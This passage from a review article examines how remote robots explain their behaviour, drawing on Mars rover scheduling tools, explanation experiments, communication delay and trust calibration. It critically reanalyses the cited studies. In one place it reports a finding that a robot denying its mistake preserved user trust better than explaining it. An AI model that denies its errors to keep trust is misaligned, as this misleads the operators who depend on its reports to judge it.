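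Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it, so only activities placed earlier can keep a later one out of the plan. Crosscheck first finds the point at which the failed activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with that activity and only the first half of the activities that came before it. If the activity now fits, the problem lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. By repeatedly halving the list, Crosscheck can search 64 activities in about six runs.

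Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all hold. It checks each constraint separately, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a combination that leaves no valid time.

Suppose a photography session may start between 10:00 and 11:30, but has to follow a drive that ends at 11:45. Each constraint leaves some valid times, but together they leave none. Crosscheck would report both constraints, and the planner could allow the photographs to start later or try to move the drive. In the worst case, the search has to check every combination of constraints, but in realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a conflict that needed more than three constraints to explain.

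Fixing the first conflict may reveal another, caused by an activity further down the list. The planners then have to run Copilot and Crosscheck again. Both programs run on Earth, so rerunning them requires no communication with the rover.

An energy shortage is harder to explain, because many activities may have contributed. If an activity would drain the battery below its minimum charge, Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before that time, largest first. In one example, the top three entries were all for heating: 836 kilojoules for the driving mechanisms, 583 for the arm and 69 for the camera mast.

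The list can include activities that did not cause the shortage. If the battery was full at noon, nothing the rover did that morning contributed to a shortage in the afternoon, but the 2020 version of Crosscheck still listed the morning's activities. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

### How Mars operators have used it

Earlier rover missions had made little use of automated scheduling, and Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) considered it crucial for Perseverance's team to trust Copilot. The developers held weekly sessions before the landing, in which science planners used Crosscheck to diagnose failed activities. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases the planners could tell what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone. Some of its terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and new users would need more training. The planners'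 feedback is encouraging, but it was reported by the tool's developers, who did not compare planning with and without Crosscheck.

By March 2021, a month after the landing, Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating every day, and Crosscheck was part of the same ground system (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). Since October 2023 the rover has also been able to adjust its schedule during the day, using an onboard planner with the same core method as Copilot. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) includes Crosscheck among the tools for this new way of working, because the team would rather find a failed activity on Earth than on Mars. The paper doesn't report how often operators open Crosscheck or how often the reasons it gives lead to a plan that works.

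Operators also had training and help from specialists. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes more than ten hours of training sessions, which over 150 staff attended. For about the first six months, a specialist in the onboard planner also joined each planning team. This makes it hard to say how much of the operators' understanding came from Crosscheck.

Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot predicts, but Perseverance may not follow that schedule. Activities on Curiosity took 28% less time on average than planned, and when an activity ends early, Perseverance's onboard planner can start the next one sooner. By 29 January 2025, the planner had executed 257 plans covering 429 Martian days and had run its scheduling process 6,917 times, or about 16 times per Martian day. An explanation given in the morning may therefore describe a schedule that the rover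 has since replaced several times.

To find out what happened, the operators use a dashboard that shows how the schedule changed during the day and a copy of the plan with the actual times. They can also simulate the flight software on Earth beforehand, but the simulation relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the original schedule.

Computing these explanations on Earth also avoids burdening the rover's very slow computer. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that scheduling, with its share of the rover's processing power, runs several thousand times slower than it would on a laptop. Zakershahrak and colleagues needed between 29 and 314 seconds on a laptop to find minimally complete explanations for five simple rover problems. At a thousandth of that speed, even the quickest would take about eight hours.

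### Explaining a controller that learned from examples

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason an operator would recognise. It doesn't contain a list of constraints that Crosscheck could search.

*Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates an offshore platform inspection system that learned from five drives by a human operator. The obstacles moved between drives, but the places to inspect stayed the same. Software inferred the operator's goals from the drives and trained networks to predict the robot's most likely path over the next five seconds. The robot uses these predictions to steer.

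The system finds reasons by using sensitivity analysis to identify the nearby objects that most affect the predicted path. This technique generally involves changing one input at a time and measuring how much the output changes. The system also uses counterfactual analysis to work out what would have to be different for the robot to take a particular path. It then puts the results into a fixed template, producing sentences such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel".

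The analysis shows that the barrel affects the path, which isn't enough to justify the word "avoid". If the operator turned left near a barrel in all five drives because the next inspection point was on the left, the network may have learned to turn left whenever it detects a barrel, even one that isn't in the way. A developer could test this in a simulation by moving the barrel well clear of the route and checking whether the robot still turns left.

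Changing one object at a time can also miss a cause. If two barrels block the way and either alone would make the robot turn, removing one changes nothing, so both may appear irrelevant. Crosscheck has a similar problem with constraints that conflict only in combination. The same solution, testing pairs when no single object makes a difference, would work here.

Predicting the next five seconds of movement may be enough on a fast link to an offshore platform, but if the signal takes five seconds to arrive, the predicted movement is over before the operator can read the explanation. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left evaluating the explanations for future work, so their demonstration doesn't show whether the sentences help operators or match what the network learned.

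### Teaching the rule behind the actions

An operator who will be out of contact for hours may benefit more from learning a robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, than from explanations of single actions. One way to teach a policy is to show people examples of the robot's behaviour and let them infer what trade-offs it makes.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes and an unknown number of extra points, m, for crossing a patch of mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, m must be at least 2. If it crosses the mud instead of taking four extra steps, m is at most 4. An operator who has seen both examples can predict that the robot will take one extra step to avoid mud but won't take five. They need another example to predict whether it will take three.

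*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether mistakes help people learn such rules. Thirty-nine online participants learned the policies of two simulated robots that moved around small grids. After watching correct examples, one group predicted the robot's path in new situations, and another did the same but also explained their reasoning. The last group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the correct path. The wrong paths came from common errors in an earlier study.

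Narayan found no significant difference between the groups on any of six hypotheses, including those about performance straight after the lesson, change in performance a day or so later, and mental effort. The results therefore don't support the claim in the thesis's abstract that explaining one's reasoning and studying wrong paths improve memory of the policy. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the other group got slightly worse. But nine people did not return for the second test, including five of the 13 in the group that explained their own predictions. If the people who left were those who had struggled most, that group's average would have risen even if nobody remembered more.

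Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The written answers may be more useful to designers. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, as in the mud example. They tended to predict the robots' paths better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the goal, although some of those groups had only two or three people.

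### Checking an explanation from a language model

Even with access to the robot's records, a large language model could choose the wrong reason from an accurate log.

Suppose the log for the robot in the damaged building contains the rubble, the unsafe floor and a low battery reading. The model generates the explanation, "The robot took the east route because its battery was low." The battery was low and the explanation sounds sensible, but the robot would have gone east with a full battery too. A person rating the explanation for clarity could not detect the mistake.

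Developers could catch it by running the planning software again, in three steps that follow from the methods above.

1. Check that every fact in the answer appears in the robot's records. The low battery passes.
2. Change the stated cause and make a new plan. With a full battery the robot still goes east, so the answer fails. With the rubble gone it would take the direct route, and with a safe floor it would go west, so both of those are real causes.
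3. Add the stated facts to the operator's model and find the best plan there. "The direct route is blocked" passes the second step but fails this one, because the operator would expect the robot to go west.

If either of two causes would have been enough on its own, the second step has to change both at once, as with the two barrels. For a neural network controller, developers would change the inputs instead of making a new plan.

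Editing the log can test the language model itself. If a locked door replaces the rubble in the log and the model's explanation still mentions rubble, the model is producing a familiar story instead of using the log. The test needs repeating on many logs, including some in which the real reason is unusual, because a model that always gives an obstacle as the reason will be right whenever an obstacle is the cause.

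## When should the robot explain, and who should start the exchange?

Designers have to decide when the robot explains itself and who starts the exchange, because even a correct explanation doesn't help an operator who is too busy to read it or never thinks to ask for it. The robot can explain itself unprompted, wait for the operator's question, or ask the operator a question instead. Delay affects these options differently, because an unprompted explanation crosses the link once, while a question and its answer take a full round trip.

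### Volunteering reasons or waiting for a question

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared the first two options in a simulated search-and-rescue task. They expected unprompted explanations to produce the best performance and awareness, partly because people would not have to ask for them. Someone who gets the right information unprompted only has to notice it and take it in, without first working out what is missing, phrasing and sending a question, and watching for the reply. But a stream of explanations is one more thing to monitor, so the researchers also expected this approach to bring the highest workload. The person may also stop thinking about what else to ask.

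A trained researcher played the robot by moving a character through a collapsed building in the computer game Minecraft and replying with scripted phrases. The 60 participants, mostly university students, believed the robot was autonomous. They watched its live video, exchanged text messages with it, and marked victims and structural changes on a paper floor plan. There was no communication delay. In each of two 20-minute missions, four blocked passages and four new openings made the robot depart from its planned route.

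Fifteen people took part in each of four conditions:

- Always explain: the robot gave its reason for each departure unprompted, and answered further questions.
- Explain if asked: the robot gave reasons only in reply to a question.
- Primed asking: the robot behaved as in "explain if asked", but participants had begun their training by asking it a question.
- Never explain: the robot replied to requests for reasons by saying that it couldn't help.

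In every condition, the robot also sent routine updates, such as which room it would enter next.

Chiou and colleagues added the primed condition after pilot tests in which most participants never asked the robot for information. Designers should therefore be aware that operators may seldom question a robot that explains itself only on request. Primed participants asked more questions than those in any other condition, but the extra questions were about the robot's location and progress. They asked no more "why" questions than participants in the ordinary "explain if asked" condition.

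According to the paper's abstract, performance and shared awareness were best supported by "a moderate level of explanations and the robot pushing information", where pushing means sending information that nobody has requested. The comparison between the four conditions gives this little support. The conditions did not differ significantly in performance, the share of victims that participants marked correctly (p = 0.73), or in shared awareness, the share of blockages and openings marked correctly (p = 0.14).

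Awareness differed in one of the six pairings of conditions. People in the "always explain" condition marked their maps more accurately than people in the primed condition (p = 0.020), but no more accurately than people whose robot never explained anything. With six pairings, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, so this difference may be due to chance. However, the "always explain" group had the least experience of Minecraft, which could have hidden a real benefit.

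Neither workload nor trust differed significantly between conditions. Participants had spent less than an hour with the robot and were very busy, rating their workload at 24.5 out of 30 on average. Chiou and colleagues also suggest that explanations may matter more when a robot's goals could conflict with the person's, which never happened in this study. The trust scores are hard to interpret because Chiou and colleagues call their average of 2.83 "moderate", although their scoring method gives totals between 2 and 34.

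### What the later analysis adds

The abstract's conclusion rests largely on a second analysis, which looked for the kinds of message that predicted good results across all four conditions. Chiou and colleagues used regression, which fits a formula to the data, and allowed the formula to curve so that it could show whether a moderate amount of one kind of message was best. Teams with a moderate number of explanations tended to do better on both measures than teams with few or many.

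But in this analysis, the researchers counted a reason as an "explanation" only when the robot gave it in answer to a "why" question. They counted reasons the robot volunteered as pushed information, along with the routine updates. The result therefore concerns how many "why" questions the robot answered, and a designer can't use it to decide how many reasons a robot should volunteer.

The results for pushed information are inconsistent. In the fitted curves, a moderate amount predicts the highest shared awareness, as the abstract suggests, but also the worst performance (the coefficients for performance are −0.07 for the amount and +0.01 for its square).

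The formulas account for only 21% of the variation in performance and 15% of the variation in awareness. They also treat each person's two missions as if they came from different people, and they can't show what causes what. For example, participants who sent the robot more information without being asked found more victims, but an attentive person would probably do both anyway.

Another problem is that the researcher playing the robot pushed more information in the "always explain" and primed conditions than in the "never explain" condition. Those two groups received similar amounts, so this doesn't explain why their maps differed. If that difference is real, a likelier reason is that primed participants spent more time typing questions and less time looking at the video and the map.

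The experiment doesn't show that a robot that volunteers reasons helps people more than one that gives none. It suggests that encouraging people to ask questions can produce more conversation without better results.

Chiou and colleagues point out that participants may have needed few explanations because they could usually see the blocked passage on the video as the robot turned away. Planners of a Mars drive have no live video, and the operator of an underwater vehicle may have only a dot on a map. For them, an explanation the robot gives without being asked may be the first sign of an obstacle.

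### Questions the robot doesn't need answered

A robot can also start an exchange by asking a question. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, propose that robots sometimes ask for advice they don't need, purely to keep people aware of what is happening. They call this performative autonomy, because the robot acts as if it had less autonomy than it has. They argue that people can take in a status update without thinking much, but have to consider the robot's situation to answer a question.

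Roy and colleagues rank a robot's possible messages by how much the robot decides for itself. The examples in the table illustrate this ranking for the waste-store rover, which has found an obstacle on the way to Waypoint B.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Acts without a message | None |
| 5 | Announces its choice, with no chance to object | "The way to B is blocked. I am going to C." |
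| 4 | Announces its choice, with a chance to object | "The way to B is blocked. I will go to C unless you stop me." |
| 3 | Suggests one option | "The way to B is blocked. I suggest going to C." |
| 2 | Asks for confirmation | "The way to B is blocked. Should I go to C?" |
| 1 | Asks the operator to choose | "The way to B is blocked. Should I go to C, go to D or wait?" |

The first sentence of each message gives the reason, and the second determines who decides. A robot can therefore explain itself at any level except the silent one, and it can ask a question without giving a reason.

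Roy and colleagues tested levels 1, 2 and 6 in two online experiments. Neither experiment included a communication delay, a real robot or trained operators. In the first, 263 people watched a simulation of Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, as it moved cargo for eight minutes. Every 80 seconds, the robot found a storage berth blocked. It then solved the problem silently, asked the participant to confirm its solution, or asked the participant to choose one. Participants also typed numbers from a running sequence throughout. In the hardest version, they typed the number that had appeared two places earlier.

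Occasionally the screen went blank and participants had to say which of three berths was blocked. They were right 62% of the time if the robot asked them to choose, 60% if it asked for confirmation and 44% if it stayed silent. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Participants' ratings of their mental workload did not depend on whether the robot asked questions.

The robot's questions may have helped simply by drawing attention to the blockage. The robot asked them when it found a berth blocked, and the memory test was about blocked berths, which the silent robot did not report. A plain statement might have worked equally well, but Roy and colleagues left that comparison for later research.

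In the second experiment, with 318 people, the robot was faulty. It sometimes misidentified the blocked berth, and it chose the wrong place for the cargo at least three times out of five. Questions no longer improved awareness overall. During the easiest number task, participants scored 59% with the silent robot, 53% when it asked them to choose, and 34% when it asked for confirmation. Being asked to choose helped during the hardest task, when participants scored 57%, compared with 38% in each of the other two conditions.

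The form of the question also affected how well people corrected the robot. When it asked them to choose, their answers were right 78% of the time and took an average of 8.7 seconds. When it asked for confirmation, they were right 54% of the time and took 15.9 seconds. Someone who approved every suggestion would have been right at most 40% of the time, so participants caught some of the robot's mistakes but missed many.

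Part of the extra time arose because people who rejected the robot's suggestion then had to say what it should do instead. Over a slow link, that step would add another round trip, which is a good reason to put all the options in the first message. However, a request for confirmation shows the operator what the robot was about to do, so it can reveal a faulty judgement that a neutral list of options would hide.

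### Adding a delay

Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues (2023), in *Worth the Wait*, tested performative autonomy with a delay and a real robot, though not with trained operators. They analysed data from 60 students and staff of an engineering university, who played a game of spending coloured resources to clear stations from a grid. A Misty II robot collected the resources in another room, where participants could watch it on video. Every 50 seconds the robot reassessed which colour to collect. If its assessment favoured a change, it announced the change, asked for confirmation or asked the participant to choose.

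The researchers describe the delays as 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but each delay applied three times in an exchange: when the robot's message travelled to the participant, when the robot processed the reply and turned, and again before it collected. The 5- and 10-second delays therefore produced total pauses of 15 and 30 seconds, plus the time the participant took to answer. The table gives the average time to finish the game and how good a teammate participants considered the robot, from 1 to 5.

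| Total pause in each exchange | Robot announces | Robot asks for confirmation | Robot asks for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 376 s; 3.9 | 395 s; 4.1 | 434 s; 4.1 |
| 15 s | 430 s; 3.5 | 534 s; 3.9 | 556 s; 4.1 |
| 30 s | 495 s; 2.3 | 589 s; 3.1 | 651 s; 3.8 |

When the robot asked for a choice instead of making an announcement, the game took 58 seconds longer without a delay and 156 seconds longer with the longest delay. But participants rated the robot that asked for a choice almost as highly with the longest delay as without one, whereas the rating of the robot that only made announcements fell by 1.6 points. Sousa Silva and colleagues suspect that people most resent having no control over a robot when they also have to wait for it. Reported workload did not depend on the delay or the kind of message. The researchers did not measure trust or situation awareness.

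Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues measured both in a second experiment, published in 2025 as *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*. They recruited 115 people from the same university and analysed data from 76, excluding most of the others for failing attention checks. The game, robot and three kinds of message were the same. The delays were 0, 15 and 30 seconds. These figures include the robot's processing time, so the pauses may well have been the same as in 2023, despite the different labels. The figures also overstate the round-trip delay as a communications engineer would measure it.

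To test awareness, the researchers hid the resource counts and asked participants which colour they had most of. Participants were right about 88% of the time, regardless of the delay or the kind of message the robot used. This time, however, questions increased workload. On a 0-to-100 questionnaire, participants averaged 46 when the robot asked for a choice, 45 when it asked for confirmation and 41 when it made announcements. At the 30-second delay, the averages were about 50 for either kind of question and 37 for announcements.

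The delay lowered trust in the robot. Average trust ratings were 5.31 with no delay, 5.22 with 15 seconds and 4.89 with 30 seconds. The total drop is about a third of a standard deviation, and the evidence for it is moderate. Participants also rated the robot less intelligent at the longest delay. The kind of message had no detectable effect on either rating.

Before every game, the researchers had reminded participants that the delay was due to the robot's remote location and was not its fault, but trust still fell. The experiment had no group without the reminder, so trust might have fallen further without it. Still, a correct explanation was evidently not enough to keep people from holding the delay against the robot. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that participants saw a slow robot as an unreliable one. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues described earlier, people also trusted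 robots less when their screens updated slowly.

### Why the experiments disagree

Roy and colleagues found that questions improved awareness without adding workload, but in the 2025 experiment questions increased workload and had no effect on awareness.

For awareness, Sousa Silva and colleagues offer two reasons. Their robot sent messages more often, which may have kept everybody well informed, and their participants could see everything they needed in one place, whereas Roy's had to switch between windows. (They say that Roy's robot communicated every 100 seconds, but according to Roy's paper it was every 80. The awareness questions came every 100.)

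A third reason, which may matter more, is that the robot with the most autonomy behaved differently in the two experiments, although Sousa Silva and colleagues say they used the same three strategies as Roy and colleagues. Roy's robot stayed silent, so that experiment compared questions with silence, while the later one compared questions with statements because its robot announced what it was about to do. Both results make sense if people mainly need to hear what the robot is doing and the form of the message matters little.

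The 2025 result is still weak evidence that statements work as well as questions, because scores of 88% left little room for improvement. It also does not support the paper's conclusion that frequent updates can improve awareness, because every version of the robot sent updates, leaving no silent robot for comparison.

The workload results are harder to reconcile. Roy's participants gave a single rating from 1 to 5. The number task raised that rating from 2.6 in its easiest version to 3.9 in its hardest, which may have hidden a small effect of the robot's questions. The two delay experiments used the same game and the same interval between messages, so message frequency can't explain why their results differ. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that the 2023 analysis missed an effect because it left out the weights that the full workload questionnaire gives to each source of effort. The 2023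 analysis also used only five of the questionnaire's six ratings.

The 13-point gap at the longest delay should also be treated with caution, because each participant played only three of the nine combinations of delay and message. In this kind of design, only one group plays each combination, always at the same point in the session, so some of the gap may reflect who was in each group or whether they played that combination first or last.

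Across the three papers, asking questions clearly takes time, and it takes more when the delay is longer. Frequent questions probably also require some effort. Questions have been shown to improve awareness only in comparison with a silent robot, and not reliably when the robot was making mistakes. None of the example messages in the two delay experiments gives a reason for the robot's choice, so the experiments don't show what a question would add to an explanation.

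A designer could avoid most of the waiting with a level 4 message, in which the robot announces its choice, gives the reason and carries on unless the operator objects. None of these experiments tested such a message. To leave time for an objection, the robot must send the announcement at least R + r before it acts. For the rover in the earlier worked example, that means at least 9 metres before the junction.

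Unnecessary questions could also make necessary ones harder to recognise. Suppose an operator learns that the waste-store rover asks about blocked routes whether or not it needs help. When the rover later can't tell an obstacle from a reflection, the operator approves its suggestion without looking at the picture. The rover could mark its optional questions as optional, but a busy operator might then ignore them, and the method only works if people think about the answer. Participants in these experiments spent eight minutes or three short games with the robot, too little time to show whether they would have stopped taking its questions seriously.

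### Explaining before and after the mission

All these approaches require the operator to have attention to spare while the robot is working. Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, points out that operators often don't. Organisations automate tasks because people are overloaded, so explanations during the work take up the attention that automation was supposed to free. The link may also be down when the operator most needs information. Miller therefore proposes giving much of this information during planning before the work and debriefing after it. Lyons, in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, likewise allows for a robot to give information before, during or after an interaction.

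Suppose the waste-store rover's operator has approved a patrol of eight waypoints in a fixed order, with five minutes for each, including the drive. If radiation reaches the orange level, the rover will return to its dock. Twelve minutes into the patrol, the operator can tell without a message that the rover should be at the third waypoint, why it is there and where it will go next. If the rover then reports that it is returning to its dock, the operator already knows the likely reason.

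This resembles the model reconciliation described in the previous section. If the operator learns a fact during planning, the robot doesn't have to send it later. The difference is that Miller wants people to learn these facts before a decision depends on them, when they have time to think about and question them.

The evidence for moving explanations out of the busy period comes mainly from human teams. Miller cites a review of debriefing studies, covering 46 samples and more than 2,000 people, in which debriefs improved effectiveness by about a quarter on average. He predicted that moving the explanations would improve awareness and reduce workload, but he had not tested this with robots and left it to later experiments.

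Findings about debriefs in human teams may not apply to robots. After a debrief, both people can change how they work, but a robot will do the same thing next time unless an engineer changes its software or the operator changes its instructions. If an engineer updates the software, some of what the operator learned from earlier debriefs may no longer be true.

Prior explanation can also leave an operator confidently wrong. If the rover in the example jams a wheel at the second waypoint and loses its link, the operator will still think it is at the third. Miller accepts that awareness based on a plan can be wrong without contact. A short, regular message confirming that the patrol is on schedule would help, because the operator could then treat silence as a sign of trouble. This would not work on a link that opens only once a day, because silence is normal there.

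Planners also cannot discuss everything that might happen. Ten conditions that may or may not hold, such as a blocked door or a low battery, can combine in 1,024 ways. General rules reduce what operators have to learn, but operators still have to remember the right rule, perhaps hours later and under pressure. The events that most need explaining are often the ones that nobody thought of during planning. Miller acknowledges that even thorough discussion can lead a team to share the same mistaken assumption.

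Mars rover teams already explain before and after the drive because their communication link leaves them little choice. With a delay of only a few seconds, designers can choose when the robot explains, and they should base that choice on whether the operator needs the explanation to decide on the next command. If the operator has just ordered the waste-store rover to Waypoint X and X is too close to a drum, the rover should report this before the operator's next command. A full account of how it weighed its alternative routes can wait for the debrief.

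## Do explanations lead operators to trust the robot the right amount?

A convincing explanation can make an operator trust a robot more, whether or not that trust is warranted. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes calibration by comparing P_auto, the robot's actual chance of completing a task, with P_trust, the user's estimate of that chance. The user overtrusts the robot if P_trust is higher than P_auto and undertrusts it if P_trust is lower.

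Suppose an operator has just taken over two rovers and expects each to complete 70% of its drives. One actually completes 95% and the other 60%. Each rover explains its last drive, and both explanations sound so sensible that the operator now expects each to complete 85%.

| Rover's actual success rate | Operator's estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
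| 95% | 70% | 85% | 25 points too low | 10 points too low |
| 60% | 70% | 85% | 10 points too high | 25 points too high |

A trust questionnaire would show a gain of 15 points for each rover. But the average error is 17.5 points both before and after, and the operator still can't tell which rover needs closer watching. To be calibrated, the operator's trust would have to rise for the better rover and fall for the worse one.

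Researchers can't see this difference if all their participants work with equally reliable robots. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which participants worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for ground troops. The system was right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants these figures. For each result, participants could review the data and the system's stated confidence. If people's trust follows reliability, they should review results more often in the 67% condition.

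### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most studies of explanation ask participants to rate their trust and treat a higher rating as a success. Tim Miller's *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) raises two objections. First, researchers usually don't know whether participants should trust the system, and trust should fall if the system is poor. Second, ratings measure the trust people report, which may differ from the trust they show in their behaviour.

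*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, lists several behavioural signs of demonstrated trust, including how often operators override the robot, how often they follow its recommendations and where they look. These signs can also mislead. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats choosing manual control as a likely sign of low trust, but an operator might also take over to practise, or because a mistake would be expensive. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends using a trust scale alongside a behavioural measure.

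A third approach is to test what people have learned. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an explanation should affect what people do, and that researchers can't measure this by asking people how clear the explanation was. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can also measure how much of the task gets done and how often the partners get in each other's way.

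Each test has a weakness. The robot's next action may be easy to guess, and a team can finish a task without using the explanations. The prediction tests also don't measure whether operators can tell if the robot will succeed. An operator might correctly predict that a rover will turn left around a rock, but not that it will then get stuck.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
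| Trust questionnaire | How much people say they trust the robot | Whether the robot deserves it |
| Acceptance of the robot's proposals | How much people rely on it | Why they accepted, and whether they should have |
| Acceptance of right and wrong proposals, counted separately | Whether reliance follows correctness | Whether people could foresee the robot's mistakes |
| Prediction of the robot's next action | Whether people understand its behaviour | Whether they know when that behaviour will fail |
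| Prediction of success, compared with the results | Calibration itself | What produced it, unless a comparison group had no explanation |

### Trusting the map but not the route

Even a well-chosen overall trust score can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much trust in one of the robot's functions and too little in another. Feng and colleagues point out that an operator may trust a robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning or choice of speed. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* recommends calibrating trust in individual functions as well as in the robot as a whole.

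Suppose a rover maps rocks correctly 98% of the time, but a quarter of its planned routes cross sand too soft for its wheels. An operator who expects both the map and the routes to be right about 85% of the time will waste time checking the map and won't check the routes carefully enough. If the rover explains, "I turned left because there was a rock ahead," the operator gets a reason to trust the map, particularly if the picture shows the rock, but no information about the sand to the left.

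Feng and colleagues argue for judging a robot's assessment of terrain partly by whether the operator agrees with it. One of their proposed scores compares the limits the two apply in borderline cases:

A = max(0, 1 − |τ_h − τ_r| / Δτ)

Here τ_h is the human's limit, τ_r is the robot's, and Δτ is a range that scales the difference. If the operator's limit is a slope of 15 degrees, the robot's is 25, and the range is 20, the score is 0.5. If a good explanation leads the operator to raise their limit to 25 degrees, the score rises to 1.

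That is an improvement only if the robot can climb a 25-degree slope. If its wheels start to slip at 18 degrees, the operator's original limit was safe and the explanation has removed the last check on a mistake. Feng and colleagues include physical feasibility and task performance among their criteria, and a high score for agreement means little without them. *Tele-Traversability* is a survey that proposes a framework, and it does not test these scores experimentally.

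### After a robot fails

Explanations are tested hardest when something has gone wrong, because the operator must then decide how much less to trust the robot. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, studied explanations of failures with 238 members of the public, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot. Two familiarisation videos showed successful missions, and five further videos showed failures. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Participants did not control the robot, and there was no communication delay.

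Each participant saw one of five styles of explanation. The table shows the gist of each for a robot with a low battery, and how participants' answers changed after they read it.

| Style | Gist of the explanation | Correct identification of the fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | It meant to go from A to B. | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It couldn't follow its planned path. | No significant change | Little change |
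| Action with history | It set off, slowed to a stop and couldn't go on. | No significant change | Rose |
| Context | It couldn't find a path because hard work had left it low on power. | Rose | Rose |
| Context with history | It set off, then slowed to a stop because hard work had left it low on power. | Rose | Rose |

The third style, describing how the robot set off and slowed down, should worry designers most because it made people more confident about what had gone wrong but, if anything, slightly less accurate. An operator might, for example, mistake a flat battery for an obstacle and try to send the robot around it.

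Trust was highest with the fifth style, and significantly higher than with the goal or the action alone. Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust if the explanation also includes context. Their comparisons don't quite establish this, because the paper reports no significant difference between context with history and context alone. The context explanation also mentions the robot's earlier hard work, so it already contains some history.

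The improvement in accuracy may also overstate what participants learned. Telling them that the robot was low on power more or less gives them the answer when they are asked why it stopped. Participants who then picked "low battery" had read the explanation, but they may not have learned anything that would help them predict the next failure.

All five groups watched the same robot fail the same missions, and nobody had established how much trust it deserved, so a group that trusted it more was not necessarily closer to the right level. The explanations with context did give people a correct cause of the failures, which is a better basis for trust than reassurance. Robb and colleagues also say that explanations help rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, at the end, so they couldn't have seen it fall and recover.

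In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 38 people as they played a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate, which at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better afterwards if the robot had given one. Webb and colleagues suggest that people working in a different place from the robot are inclined to doubt its integrity when it refuses a request, because they can't see what it is dealing with. Most remote operators work under the same condition, although this study only tested people playing a game.

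Operators should regain trust in the robot if it stayed where it was to fight a more dangerous fire. But an equally fluent explanation might also restore their trust when the robot had misjudged which fire was more dangerous and they were right to trust it less.

The delivery study shows that restored trust can have little to do with whether the robot deserves it. The study models trust as a state that switches between high and low. After a failure, a long explanation was the response most likely to move trust from low to high, with a probability of 0.1. A short explanation helped preserve high trust but did not repair low trust. Denying the mistake was more effective than explaining it at keeping trust high, apparently because people then blamed something else. The paper argues that a denial is acceptable if it is true and the robot explains the real cause, but a trust score doesn't show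 whether the denial was true.

### Explanations and status displays in a search

A later study by some of the researchers who ran the Minecraft search-and-rescue experiment in the previous section tested explanations and status displays separately. About 60 people from Arizona State University watched what appeared to be live video from a robot in a collapsed building. They reported victims and hazards. Whenever the robot broke down, they had to work out why it had stopped. The video was a recording, and a researcher typed the robot's replies. The experiment had no communication delay.

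One version of the robot answered any question about the mission. Another answered only questions about its location, but came with a live map and icons for problems such as overheating or a low battery. A third had both the full answers and the map and icons, and a fourth had neither. People who used the fourth version scored lowest for situation awareness, and the other three groups did not differ reliably. The scoring favoured the groups with more information, because it gave points for identifying why the robot had stopped, which they could often learn directly from the icons or the robot's answers.

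Trust in the whole team was also lowest in the version with neither feature. Trust in the robot itself did not differ significantly between the four versions, so the experiment provides little evidence that explanations raise it.

The change in trust between the first mission and the second is better evidence about calibration. The robot broke down twice in the first mission and six times in the second, and trust in it fell steeply. Trust should fall when a robot becomes less reliable, although the second mission was also longer and busier, which may also have lowered trust. The fall was about the same whichever version people had. Explanations therefore didn't keep trust high as the robot got worse, but they didn't make people noticeably more sensitive to the change either.

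In the trust questionnaire, participants estimated what percentage of the time the robot had worked successfully, made errors or malfunctioned. The researchers combined these answers into a single total. Comparing each estimate with how often the event actually happened would have shown more exactly how far each person over- or undertrusted the robot.

### Diagnosing spacecraft faults

Two experiments with Daphne, an assistant that helps people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults, come closer to testing calibration. Daphne only recommends diagnoses, so it is not a robot, but its users face a similar choice about how far to believe it.

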